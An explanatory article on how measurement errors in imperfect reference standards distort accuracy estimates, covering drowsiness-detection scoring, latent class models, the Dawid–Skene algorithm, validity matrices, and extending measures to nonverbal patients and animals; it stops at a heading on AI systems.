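The European drowsiness test scores warning systems against drivers' self-ratings, so its results depend on the errors in both. Using EEG or an observer as the reference would replace the errors in self-ratings with different ones. Statisticians have worked out how such errors distort a score, and they can sometimes estimate the error rates of several imperfect measures at once. To do this, they have to assume something about how the errors arise, usually that errors in different measures are unrelated.

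### How errors in the reference distort a score

Suppose researchers test a camera system on 1,000 drives, and the driver is drowsy on 300 of them. The camera's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The researchers don't know which drives involve drowsiness, so they use an observer's ratings as the reference. The observer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

Suppose also that the camera and the observer make unrelated errors once the driver's true state is fixed, an assumption called conditional independence. Among drowsy drivers, for example, the camera is just as likely to miss those the observer missed as those the observer caught. The camera and the observer then both flag the same 216 of the 300 drowsy drives (90% × 80%) and the same 7 of the 700 alert drives (10% × 10%).

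| | Driver drowsy | Driver alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the drive | 216 | 7 | 223 |
| Only the camera flags it | 54 | 63 | 117 |
| Only the observer flags it | 24 | 63 | 87 |
| Neither flags it | 6 | 567 | 573 |

The researchers see only the last column. The observer flags 310 drives and the camera flags 223 of those, so the camera's apparent sensitivity is 223/310, or 72%. The observer leaves 690 drives unflagged and the camera agrees on 573 of them, so the camera's apparent specificity is 83%. The camera is right 90% of the time, but it looks much worse because the comparison counts the observer's mistakes as the camera's.

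In general, let p be the prevalence, s₁ and t₁ the sensitivity and specificity of the proxy, and s₂ and t₂ those of the reference. With unrelated errors,

apparent sensitivity = [p s₁s₂ + (1 − p)(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)] / [p s₂ + (1 − p)(1 − t₂)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) t₁t₂ + p(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)] / [(1 − p) t₂ + p(1 − s₂)]

Now suppose the camera and the observer are no more accurate than before, but their errors overlap as fully as possible. The camera misses 30 drowsy drives, and the observer misses the same 30 plus another 30. Both raise the same 70 false alarms. The camera then flags all 310 drives that the observer flags, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. It agrees with the observer on 660 of the other 690 drives, so its apparent specificity is 96%.

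The errors are unlikely to overlap completely, but some overlap is plausible. A camera and an observer both look at the eyelids, so a driver who squints may mislead both. Observers in the study by Ahlstrom and colleagues called fewer drivers alert in night-time clips, and two observers who share that tendency will make some of the same mistakes. If errors overlap as little as possible, the camera's apparent sensitivity is 68% and its apparent specificity is 81%. Depending on the overlap, the same camera and observer could therefore produce an apparent sensitivity anywhere between 68% and 100%.

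Medical researchers have mostly worried about accuracy scores that are too low. Torrance (1994) gives the example of junior doctors whose diagnoses are checked against a senior colleague's. If the senior doctor is sometimes wrong, the juniors will generally seem to make more errors than they do. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention that computer diagnosis had looked worse than it was because researchers treated the physician's diagnosis as correct. Both examples assume that the errors of the measure being tested are unrelated to those of the reference. A junior doctor who trained under the senior one may make some of the same mistakes and therefore look more accurate than she is.

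### Corrections that use a known error rate

Prevalence affects the size of the distortion. If only 5% of drivers were drowsy, the camera's apparent sensitivity would fall from 72% to 34%, because most of the drives the observer flagged would be false alarms. Its apparent specificity would be 89%, close to the true 90%. Greenberg and Jekel therefore suggested in 1969 that researchers estimate a new test's false-positive rate where the condition is rare and its false-negative rate where it is common. If the test's errors are unrelated to the reference's, this method gives nearly the right answers even if researchers treat the reference as perfect.

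If researchers know the reference's error rates, they can also solve the equations directly. In the example, the observer flags 31% of the drives. Because the observer has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, 30% of the drivers must be drowsy. The camera flags 34% of the drives, and both flag 22.3%. Researchers can use these two figures to recover the camera's true sensitivity and specificity, which are both 90%.

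The correction fails if the camera's and observer's errors overlap. Complete overlap would give a sensitivity of 131%, which is clearly impossible. A smaller overlap is more likely to mislead because the result can look believable. For example, if the camera and observer both flagged 240 drives instead of 223, the corrected sensitivity would be 98%, which is too high.

Another approach is to recheck only the disagreements with a third test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect references, calls this discrepancy analysis and explains that researchers generally advise against it because its results are biased. In the example, this happens even if the third test is perfect. If the camera's and observer's errors are unrelated, the third test settles the 204 drives on which they disagree but leaves the 13 on which both are wrong. The camera's sensitivity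 then appears to be 92% and its specificity 91%. If the errors overlap completely, the camera and observer disagree on 30 drives. After the third test settles those, the camera seems to be right on every drive, although it is wrong on 100.

A developer who corrects self-ratings only when they disagree with a camera does much the same thing. She would also have to recheck some of the drives on which the two agree to find the mistakes they share.

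### Counting facts and unknowns

Latent class analysis can estimate measures' error rates when none are known in advance. It assumes that every case belongs to one of a few hidden classes, such as "drowsy" and "alert", and finds the error rates and prevalence that best explain the pattern of results.

Whether this can work depends first on the number of unknowns. Two yes-or-no measures give four combinations of results, whose proportions must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent facts. The five unknowns are the prevalence and each measure's sensitivity and specificity. Many different answers therefore fit equally well. The totals in the camera example fit the true figures, but they fit just as well if the observer is perfect, 31% of drivers are drowsy and the camera has a sensitivity of 72%. They also fit if the camera is perfect, 34% are drowsy and the observer catches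 66% of them.

Hui and Walter solved the problem by adding a second population. This doubles the number of facts to six but adds only one unknown, the second prevalence, which makes six unknowns as well. Their method depends on three assumptions:

- The two measures make unrelated errors in each state.
- Each measure has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The prevalence differs between the populations.

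The first assumption, independence, matters more than the count suggests. Each population's results are a mix of the pattern drowsy people produce and the pattern alert people produce, in proportions set by the prevalence of drowsiness. If researchers plot these mixes, they all lie on a straight line, with the two pure patterns at or beyond the outermost points. Independence lets researchers locate the pure patterns, because normally the measures' results are unrelated at no more than two points on such a line. Without independence, the amount of shared error in each state is also unknown, which adds two unknowns. More populations can't supply the missing information, because they only add points on the same line.

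Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They had results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalence was 3% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium.

| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |
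| Estimated false-negative rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| False-negative rate in patients with a positive culture | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The last row comes from 362 patients in whom doctors had confirmed tuberculosis by culturing the bacteria. It agrees well with the estimates, though these patients may overlap with the second population, which came from the same sanatorium study. The agreement is still somewhat surprising. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their own tests measure a skin reaction, so both might well miss a person whose skin reacts weakly.

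The assumption of equal error rates may be harder to meet with drivers. In the track studies that Abe reviewed, PERCLOS seemed less sensitive in older drivers, so the assumption may not hold if the two populations are different age groups, as Hui and Walter suggest. Comparing rested and sleep-deprived drivers would give very different prevalences, but a driver who counts as drowsy after a night awake is probably sleepier, and easier to detect, than one who counts as drowsy after lunch. Psychologists call a similar requirement measurement invariance. As Sühr and colleagues define it, people with the same level of a trait must have the same distribution of scores regardless of their group.

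### Why three measures can be enough

With three measures, one population can be enough to estimate their accuracy. The eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no results give seven independent proportions, which matches the number of unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each measure.

The three measures help because, with unrelated errors, two of them can agree more often than chance only if both respond to the state. Let J stand for a measure's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so that J is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect measure. For measures A and B,

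share that both flag − share expected by chance = p(1 − p) × J_A × J_B

The camera and the observer agree in flagging 22.3% of the drives. Chance alone would give 34% × 31%, or 10.5%. The difference of 11.8 percentage points equals 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, which matches the formula.

Researchers can calculate this excess for A and B, for A and C, and for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels J_B and J_C and leaves p(1 − p) × J_A². Researchers can then use how often all three measures flag the same case to separate the prevalence from J_A. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived explicit formulas of this kind, concluded that the formulas have no basis when the errors are related, and advised against using the method in practice.

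### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Often several people each label many items, and researchers want the correct labels as well as the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for patient records, in which different doctors may record different answers. The "EM" in the title stands for expectation-maximisation, which here means switching back and forth between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates. For clips of drivers, it would work like this:

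1. Give every clip a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct. Calculate the prevalence of drowsiness, and how often each rater answers "drowsy" when the driver is drowsy and when the driver is alert.
3. For each clip, multiply the prevalence by the probability that a drowsy driver would receive exactly these ratings. Do the same for an alert driver. The drowsy figure divided by the sum of both is the probability that the driver was drowsy.
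4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities as the labels, so that a clip with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a drowsy clip and 0.3 of an alert one. Then repeat step 3, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

In this invented example, three raters judge 1,000 clips, half of which show drowsy drivers. Each rater is equally accurate with drowsy and alert drivers, which keeps the arithmetic short. The last two columns show the estimated probability that rater A is right.

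| Ratings | Clips | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 450 | 99% | 98% |
| A and B against C | 210 | 87% | 90% |
| A and C against B | 210 | 87% | 90% |
| B and C against A | 130 | 32% | 62% |

A is in the majority for 870 clips, and B and C for 790 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 87%, 79% and 79%. When A disagrees with both B and C, the algorithm compares 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 (A is right and the others are wrong) with 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 (A is wrong and the others are right), and calculates a 32% chance that A is right.

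Because A now gets some credit for these clips, the estimates for B and C fall. The algorithm then gives B and C less weight, which raises the estimated probability that A is right in the next round. This probability passes 50% in the seventh round, and from then on the algorithm chooses A's answer over the one B and C share. With further rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for A and 70% each for B and C. Convergence is slow in this example, consistent with Dawid and Skene's description of the method as "slow but sure".

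The algorithm identifies A as the most accurate rater because A agrees with each of the other two on 660 clips, while they agree with each other on only 580. If the raters' errors are unrelated, the final labels are correct 90% of the time, compared with 87% for majority vote. The algorithm follows A in this case, so A's labels alone would work just as well, but B and C were needed to show that A was the best.

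The method also works with more than two labels. Each rater then has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true state. *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980) used a related method to study ten anaesthetists' judgments of whether 200 patients were fit for an operation. The paper, which Skene co-wrote, puts "true" in inverted commas when describing each patient's estimated fitness.

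Researchers can sometimes check these estimates against true labels. *BayesPath* (2026) uses a modified version of the algorithm to estimate the mistakes of a system that identifies tissue on microscope slides, using only the system's answers. The true labels showed that the algorithm had detected the main mistakes, such as identifying heart tissue as muscle. Researchers also use the algorithm to combine the judgements of language models, as *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) does with two models and 400 human labels.

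The algorithm can't identify which hidden class is the drowsy one, because the model fits the data just as well if every rater's answers mean the opposite of what researchers think. Researchers normally settle this by assuming that the raters do better than chance. The algorithm can also stop at a local maximum, a solution that fits better than similar ones but isn't the best overall, so researchers should try different starting points.

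### When the errors are related

The ratings in the example would look exactly the same if A were the worst rater. Suppose A watches both the driver's face and the steering, B watches only the face, and C only the steering. A might then share some mistakes with B and others with C. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Ratings | Clips | A right if errors are unrelated | A right if A shares errors with B and C |
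|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 450 | 441 | 423 |
| A and B against C | 210 | 189 | 132 |
| A and C against B | 210 | 189 | 132 |
| B and C against A | 130 | 81 | 13 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900** | **700** |

In the last column, A is right for 700 clips, and B and C are each right for 750. The researchers would see only the second column, which is the same in both cases. The algorithm would fit these counts perfectly and estimate A's accuracy at 90%.

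*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that this problem is general. If a model makes the wrong assumption about how errors are related, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased, even if it allows for some kind of related errors. With only a few tests, the usual checks of how well a model fits may not show which assumption is right. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two forms of dependence are usually very hard to tell apart even with ten tests, and few studies could use that many.

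The direction of the error is easier to predict. Measures that make the same mistakes tend to look more accurate than they are, and a measure with unrelated errors tends to look less accurate. Suppose three measures, A, B and C, are each right 80% of the time in a group where half the people are drowsy. A's errors are unrelated to the others', but B and C are both wrong in 8% of cases, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Latent class analysis would then estimate that B and C are 86% accurate and A only 75%. So two eyelid measures could make an EEG look less accurate than them, even if all three were equally good.

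Adding measures helps only to a limited extent, because it also adds pairs that may share errors. Four measures give 15 facts for estimating nine unknowns if their errors are unrelated. But they form six pairs, and each pair may share errors in both states, which adds 12 unknowns for a total of 21. Researchers therefore have to choose which pairs to model as sharing errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, which compared four ways of finding pneumonia in hospital data, started with a model of unrelated errors and then allowed for dependence in selected pairs.

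Difficult cases can also make errors overlap, because everyone is more likely to get them wrong. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, find that Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce some features of real ratings, and they extend it to allow for differences between items, including difficulty. This should help when a hard clip makes raters guess, but it helps less when a clip misleads them. All ten experts chose the wrong clip of the Swedish bus driver who later had a microsleep. Because they all agreed, the case would look easy in a model that uses only their answers.

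Some researchers are less worried than Pepe and Janes about assuming that tests make independent errors. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of related errors between different laboratory tests for a gene variant, and argues that the assumption is sometimes reasonable. It is plausible when laboratories use different methods to look for a specific piece of DNA, but much less plausible when several measures of sleepiness are taken from the same face.

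The best remedy is to learn the true state in some cases. A summary by the US National Institutes of Health describes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd in which knowing the true state in even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. This is useful when an accurate test exists but is too expensive or unpleasant to give to everyone. Sleep researchers don't have such a test, except perhaps for the moment when someone falls asleep.

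### A hidden class may not be the intended state

Even if a model fits well, its hidden class is only a statistical grouping that explains why the measures agree. Researchers give it a name such as "drowsy" or "diseased", but they need other evidence that the name is right.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) examines what happens when a model's hidden class differs from the true one. It builds on a result by Uebersax, which implies that under fairly common conditions, fitting the model in effect selects the hidden class that minimises the measures' error rates. The measures then look more accurate than they are. In one example, 666 people took three hearing tests, and researchers also had a gold standard.

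| Hearing test | Sensitivity, gold standard | Sensitivity, latent class | Specificity, gold standard | Specificity, latent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 84% | 60% | 87% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 46% | 69% |

The latent class estimates are all too high, by 14 to 27 percentage points. The model also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, compared with 42% by the gold standard. It had seven unknowns for seven facts, so checking its fit could not have revealed the problem.

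In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, then checked the university's records. About a quarter of those with a D or an F failed to report it when asked directly, but the model estimated that only 2% had. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or were ashamed of it, presumably gave the same wrong answer more than once, and the model counted their consistent answers as correct. Its hidden class was probably closer to "people who admit to a bad grade" than to "people who had one". Three questionnaires about sleepiness could fail in the same way if lorry drivers hide their sleepiness for fear of losing their licences.

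Sometimes it isn't clear what the true class should be. Spencer describes an analysis of 411 American burglary and car-theft trials for which researchers knew both the jury's verdict and the judge's opinion. The analysts used Hui and Walter's method, with the two crimes as the two populations, and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants. But "guilty" might mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it. Judge and jury also heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar could have misled both. And the judges' estimated rate of wrongly favouring conviction was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points, which makes the estimate almost uninformative.

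### Separating sleepiness from boredom

If several measures of sleepiness agree, they might all be measuring boredom. To check for this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two states by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes this approach as partly an attempt to give researchers a practical method, which Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network had not provided.

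The following results are invented. Drivers rate their own sleepiness and boredom, an observer rates both from video, and a program estimates both from EEG. The figures in bold are correlations between different measures of the same state, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Self: sleepy | Self: bored | Observer: sleepy | Observer: bored | EEG: sleepy | EEG: bored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
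| **Self: sleepy** | (0.85) | | | | | |
| **Self: bored** | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | | |
| **Observer: sleepy** | **0.30** | 0.28 | (0.75) | | | |
| **Observer: bored** | 0.27 | **0.32** | 0.65 | (0.70) | | |
| **EEG: sleepy** | **0.55** | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.26 | (0.80) | |
| **EEG: bored** | 0.18 | **0.25** | 0.22 | **0.24** | 0.40 | (0.70) |

Measures of the same state should correlate, which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of the other state, which is discriminant validity. The self-rating and the EEG estimate of sleepiness do well on both criteria. They correlate at 0.55 with each other, but each correlates at only about 0.2 with the other method's measure of boredom.

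The observer's sleepiness ratings are poor. They correlate 0.30 with the drivers' own sleepiness ratings, but almost as strongly with how bored the drivers say they are (0.28), and much more strongly with the observer's own boredom ratings (0.65). The observer seems to be judging something like general listlessness and recording it as both sleepiness and boredom. A study that measured only sleepiness would have found the 0.30 correlation but could not have shown this overlap with boredom.

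The matrix can only reveal confusion with states that researchers included. If every method also responds to mental effort, for example, a matrix covering only sleepiness and boredom won't show it. The methods also have to be genuinely different, since two cameras measuring the same eyelids would agree for reasons unrelated to the state.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Random error makes correlations weaker. If the observer's attention wanders, the ratings will match the drivers' sleepiness less well even if the observer is right on average. A standard formula estimates how strongly two measures would correlate without such random errors:

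corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If two measures correlate 0.40 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.40 / √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.62. The formula works because reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. Random error adds to each measure's variance but doesn't make the two vary together, so it lowers the correlation between them.

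In the invented matrix, the correction strengthens the evidence against the observer's ratings. The correlation between the observer's ratings of sleepiness and boredom rises from 0.65 to 0.90, so apart from random error the two ratings are nearly the same. The correlation between the observer's and the drivers' ratings of sleepiness rises only from 0.30 to 0.38.

The correction assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. Suppose 0.10 of the observed correlation of 0.40 arises because both measures drift upwards after dark, whether or not the driver is sleepy. The part that reflects sleepiness should then be 0.30 / √0.42, or 0.46, but the correction gives 0.62 because it enlarges the shared error too. The reliabilities must also be those of the scores researchers use, because the average of several raters' scores is more reliable than a single rater's score. If the reliabilities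 are too low, the corrected correlation is too high and can exceed 1.

A reliable measure may still measure the wrong thing, so some researchers test measures against an outcome that the state should affect. Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) do this for features of people's jobs in *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, comparing survey answers with a language model's estimates and treating neither as the truth. In the simplest case, the extra variance in the outcome that a measure explains equals the extra variance the true state would explain, multiplied by the square of the measure's correlation with that state. If EEG explained 12% of the variance in slow braking and self-ratings explained 8%, EEG's squared correlation with sleepiness would be 1.5 times that of self-ratings.

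This holds only if each measure is related to the outcome through the state alone. Eye closure would not meet this condition if the outcome were lapses on the PVT, because closed eyes can cause lapses directly.

### What each method assumes and can establish

Researchers can use these methods together. A multitrait-multimethod matrix may show that two measures share errors before researchers put them into a latent class model that assumes their errors are independent. To find out whether the hidden state is sleepiness, they still need experiments that deliberately change how sleepy people are.

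| Method | What it assumes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against one reference | The reference is correct, or its error rates are known and its errors are unrelated to the proxy's | Agreement with the reference, or the proxy's accuracy after correction |
| Two measures in two populations (Hui and Walter) | Unrelated errors, the same error rates in both populations, and different prevalences | Error rates for both measures and the prevalence of a hidden class in each population |
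| Three measures in one population | Unrelated errors, and all three measures respond to the same hidden class | Error rates for each measure and the prevalence of that class |
| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | Unrelated errors, and raters who mostly do better than chance | Error rates for each rater and a probable label for each item |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Genuinely different methods, and a rival state that researchers have thought to measure | Whether measures of a state agree with each other and differ from measures of that rival |
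| Correction for unreliability | Random, unrelated errors and accurate estimates of reliability | How strongly two measures would correlate without random error |

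## Extending a measure to subjects who cannot report reliably

Newborn babies, people with severe brain injuries and animals can't describe their own states, so researchers can't check other measures against self-report. Instead, they usually calibrate a measure on subjects whose reports they trust, then apply it to those who can't report. For example, they might find the brain signal that best separates volunteers who say they are in pain from those who say they are not, then look for it in a patient who can't speak.

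This procedure assumes that the link between the state and the measure is the same in both groups. Suppose nurses score patients' facial expressions from 0 to 10. Patients who say they are in pain score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 3 catches 84% of them. The nurses then use the same cutoff for stroke patients with weak facial muscles, who feel just as much pain but score only 3 on average, and it catches half of them. The scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because low scores could also mean that the patients were comfortable.

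### Why reports of pain have special standing

In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its 1979 definition of pain, which the World Health Organization had adopted. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains the changes. Under the new definition, pain is an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either accompanies actual or possible damage to the body's tissues or resembles an experience that does. According to the accompanying notes, a person's report of pain should be respected, but speech is only one way to express pain, and a human or animal who can't communicate may still feel it.

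Reports have this standing because pain is an experience, and the task force behind the definition wanted to describe it from the point of view of the person who has it. No physical finding matches pain closely enough to justify rejecting a person's report of it. In people with knee arthritis, the damage on a scan often doesn't match the pain they report, and conditions such as fibromyalgia can hurt without any clear damage. An earlier IASP task force concluded that brain imaging could help explain pain but could not replace people's reports of it.

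People can respect a report without treating it as infallible. The 2019 draft of the note said that people should accept and respect a report of pain, but the final version says only that they should respect it. Some commenters on the draft had raised the problem of patients who misrepresent pain for gain.

The 1979 definition covered pain "described in terms of" tissue damage. According to *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*, critics said that this did not fit infants or patients with dementia. The task force considered "perceived as such damage" instead, but dropped it because it might exclude the same people. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told the task force that the old wording confused what pain is with how others can tell that someone has it. If these are separate questions, a report can be the best evidence of pain without being part of what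 pain is.

To judge pain in patients who can't speak, nurses use observational scales, which give points for signs such as grimacing, moaning, tense muscles and guarding a sore body part. Developers of such scales usually check that two nurses who watch the same patient give similar scores. They also test whether scores change as the pain should, rising when nurses turn a patient who has just had surgery, rising much less when they take her blood pressure, and falling after a painkiller. Where possible, developers also compare the scores with self-ratings from patients who can speak.

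Comparing a patient's pain scores when she is turned and when her blood pressure is taken is useful because it needs no report from her, only the knowledge that moving hurts most people after surgery. But it can't fully separate pain from fear or discomfort. Many strong painkillers also make people drowsy, so a patient may grimace less while still in pain. Comparing scores with self-ratings handles these problems better, but it again assumes that the measure works the same way in patients who can't speak. Patients who can speak are often less ill and may show pain differently. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a patient with severe dementia or paralysis is comfortable.

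### A brain index calibrated on people who could report

After a severe brain injury, doctors may not know whether a patient feels anything. In a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, patients open their eyes but show only reflexes. In a minimally conscious state, they sometimes do things that reflexes can't explain, such as following an object with their eyes. Doctors distinguish the two with a bedside examination, but a conscious patient who can't move may fail it.

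The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse, so the patient doesn't have to do anything. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, describe how to compute it:

1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, about every two seconds. Sixty electrodes record the EEG response.
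2. A program estimates the activity at many points in the cortex. It makes a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A cell contains a 1 if the pulse produced significant activity there, and a 0 if it did not.
3. The program counts how many different patterns it needs to build up the table, using the Lempel–Ziv method, which is related to common ways of compressing files.
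4. It adjusts this count for the share of 1s, because a table with very few 1s will look simple whatever their arrangement.

For example, the sequence 0000000000000000 needs two patterns, a 0 and then repeats of it. The sequence 0101010101010101 needs three, and 0001101001000101 needs six. The index is low if the response stays in one place, or if it spreads widely but takes the same form everywhere, as it may in deep sleep. The index is high only if activity reaches many areas and differs between them, which the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* calls integration and differentiation.

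*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set the cutoff using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, some healthy and others with brain injuries but able to communicate. The unconscious conditions were non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. The conscious conditions were wakefulness, dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, during which people can have experiences without responding. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups of conditions perfectly.

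Dreaming and ketamine make this a better test, because an index that detected only responsiveness would have failed on them. But the result is perfect partly because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best for these same people. Reports given after waking can also be wrong, since people may forget their dreams.

The researchers then applied the cutoff to patients who couldn't communicate, and Sinitsyn and colleagues did the same with new patients in Moscow.

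| Patients above the cutoff | Casarotto and colleagues | Sinitsyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 (95%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Vegetative | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The minimally conscious patients provide a test of the extension because their behaviour gives independent evidence that they are conscious. The index rarely missed them. However, the Moscow result is not fully independent, because Casarotto co-authored the study and helped analyse the recordings, though without knowing the diagnoses.

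There is no comparable group for measuring how often the index wrongly classifies a brain-injured patient as conscious. The 13 vegetative patients above the cutoff may have been conscious, or their injured brains may have produced complex responses without consciousness. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four high-scoring vegetative patients. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. The researchers had no outcomes for the low-scoring vegetative patients, so nobody can tell whether the high scorers did better.

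The index does not reflect consciousness when the pulse hits damaged cortex, which produces no measurable response even in a patient who is awake and aware. Researchers therefore aim the coil at intact tissue, try several places if they can, and use the highest value. In Moscow they could test only one place in half the patients, so some of those values may be too low.

### Patients who respond only in a brain scan

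Other tests require the patient to perform a mental task. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the first well-known case, which Owen and colleagues published in 2006. A 23-year-old woman had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home while they tracked blood flow in her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Each task increased blood flow in the same areas as in healthy volunteers.

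The woman's response is closer to a report than a high PCI value is, because her brain activity changed with the instructions. The researchers still needed scans of healthy volunteers to know what imagining tennis looks like, but they didn't need a general cutoff for consciousness. They also had to assume that the activity came from following the instruction and wasn't an automatic reaction to the word "tennis".

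*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) tested 353 patients at six centres for such hidden responses, using fMRI, EEG or both while the patients tried to follow commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". The table shows how many tested positive on at least one of these.

| Tests | No visible response to commands | Visible response to commands |
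|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| **All patients** | **60 of 241 (25%)** | **43 of 112 (38%)** |

About a quarter of the 241 patients with no visible response had a brain response. But 101 of the 241 were minimally conscious and already showed other signs of awareness. Of the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) had a brain response. Yet *Can she hear me?*, an article on what such responses mean for patient care, says that up to one in four patients diagnosed as vegetative may respond in this way.

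The tests missed 69 of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly. In these patients, brain scans were much less sensitive than observing behaviour, although a scan may seem more direct. The tests also missed up to 30% of the healthy volunteers in the centres' earlier trials.

Bodien and colleagues give several reasons why a patient who can follow commands may still test negative. She has to keep up the mental task for minutes, whereas at the bedside she may only have to squeeze a hand. Her alertness may vary from one hour to the next. The researchers also used strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives. They therefore treat a positive result as good evidence that a patient can follow commands, but do not treat a negative result as evidence that she can't.

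If the tests were equally sensitive in both groups and gave no false positives, about 65% of the patients without a visible response could follow commands (the 25% who tested positive divided by a sensitivity of 38%). But a paralysed patient with a clear mind may do the task better than a confused patient who can move. If the sensitivity were therefore 60% for patients who can follow commands without showing it, the estimate would fall to 41%. Nobody knows the right figure, because the tests' sensitivity can be measured only in patients whose behaviour shows that they understand.

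The two tests also agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04. Low sensitivity explains some of this, since each test may detect different patients. Bodien and colleagues also suggest that awareness fluctuates or that the tests measure different abilities. False positives would also lower agreement. The share of hidden responders ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients, so the overall figure of 25% can't safely be applied to another hospital.

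### From human patients to animals

A patient with a brain injury has the same kind of brain as the volunteers used to calibrate a test, and she was once healthy. Her injury may have changed how the measure relates to her state, but researchers can partly check this by testing injured patients who can still communicate. Animals can't provide this check, so researchers studying animal pain have to look for effects similar to those pain has in people.

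In an essay republished by York University's news site YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe three markers of pain in animals. An animal may nurse a wound until it heals. It may give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is strong enough. It may also learn to avoid a place where it was hurt and prefer one where it could get a painkiller. A simple reflex could explain why an animal pulls away from heat, but not why it weighs the harm against a reward or later seeks out a painkiller.

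The inference for monkeys and rats also rests on their shared ancestry with humans. According to Andrews and Birch, the common ancestor of all mammals was very probably conscious, and mammals still have similar brains. An octopus's brain is organised very differently, and its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. The case for octopuses depends more on behaviour, and on the idea that feelings may have evolved more than once because they help animals meet their needs. Evidence of this kind helped to persuade the United Kingdom to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters in law as sentient, or able to feel.

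Studying only humans creates what Andrews and Birch call the N = 1 problem. Even a perfect theory of how conscious and unconscious processing differ in people would not show which of those differences are essential and which are accidents of human biology. If feelings evolved separately in vertebrates, octopuses and insects, features common to all three would be better candidates for what is essential. But researchers have to decide that an octopus can feel before they use it as evidence of what feeling requires. Andrews and Birch don't think this is circular, because an animal that shows many different markers of feeling probably does feel, whichever theory turns out to be right.

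### Why human-like signs mean less in AI systems

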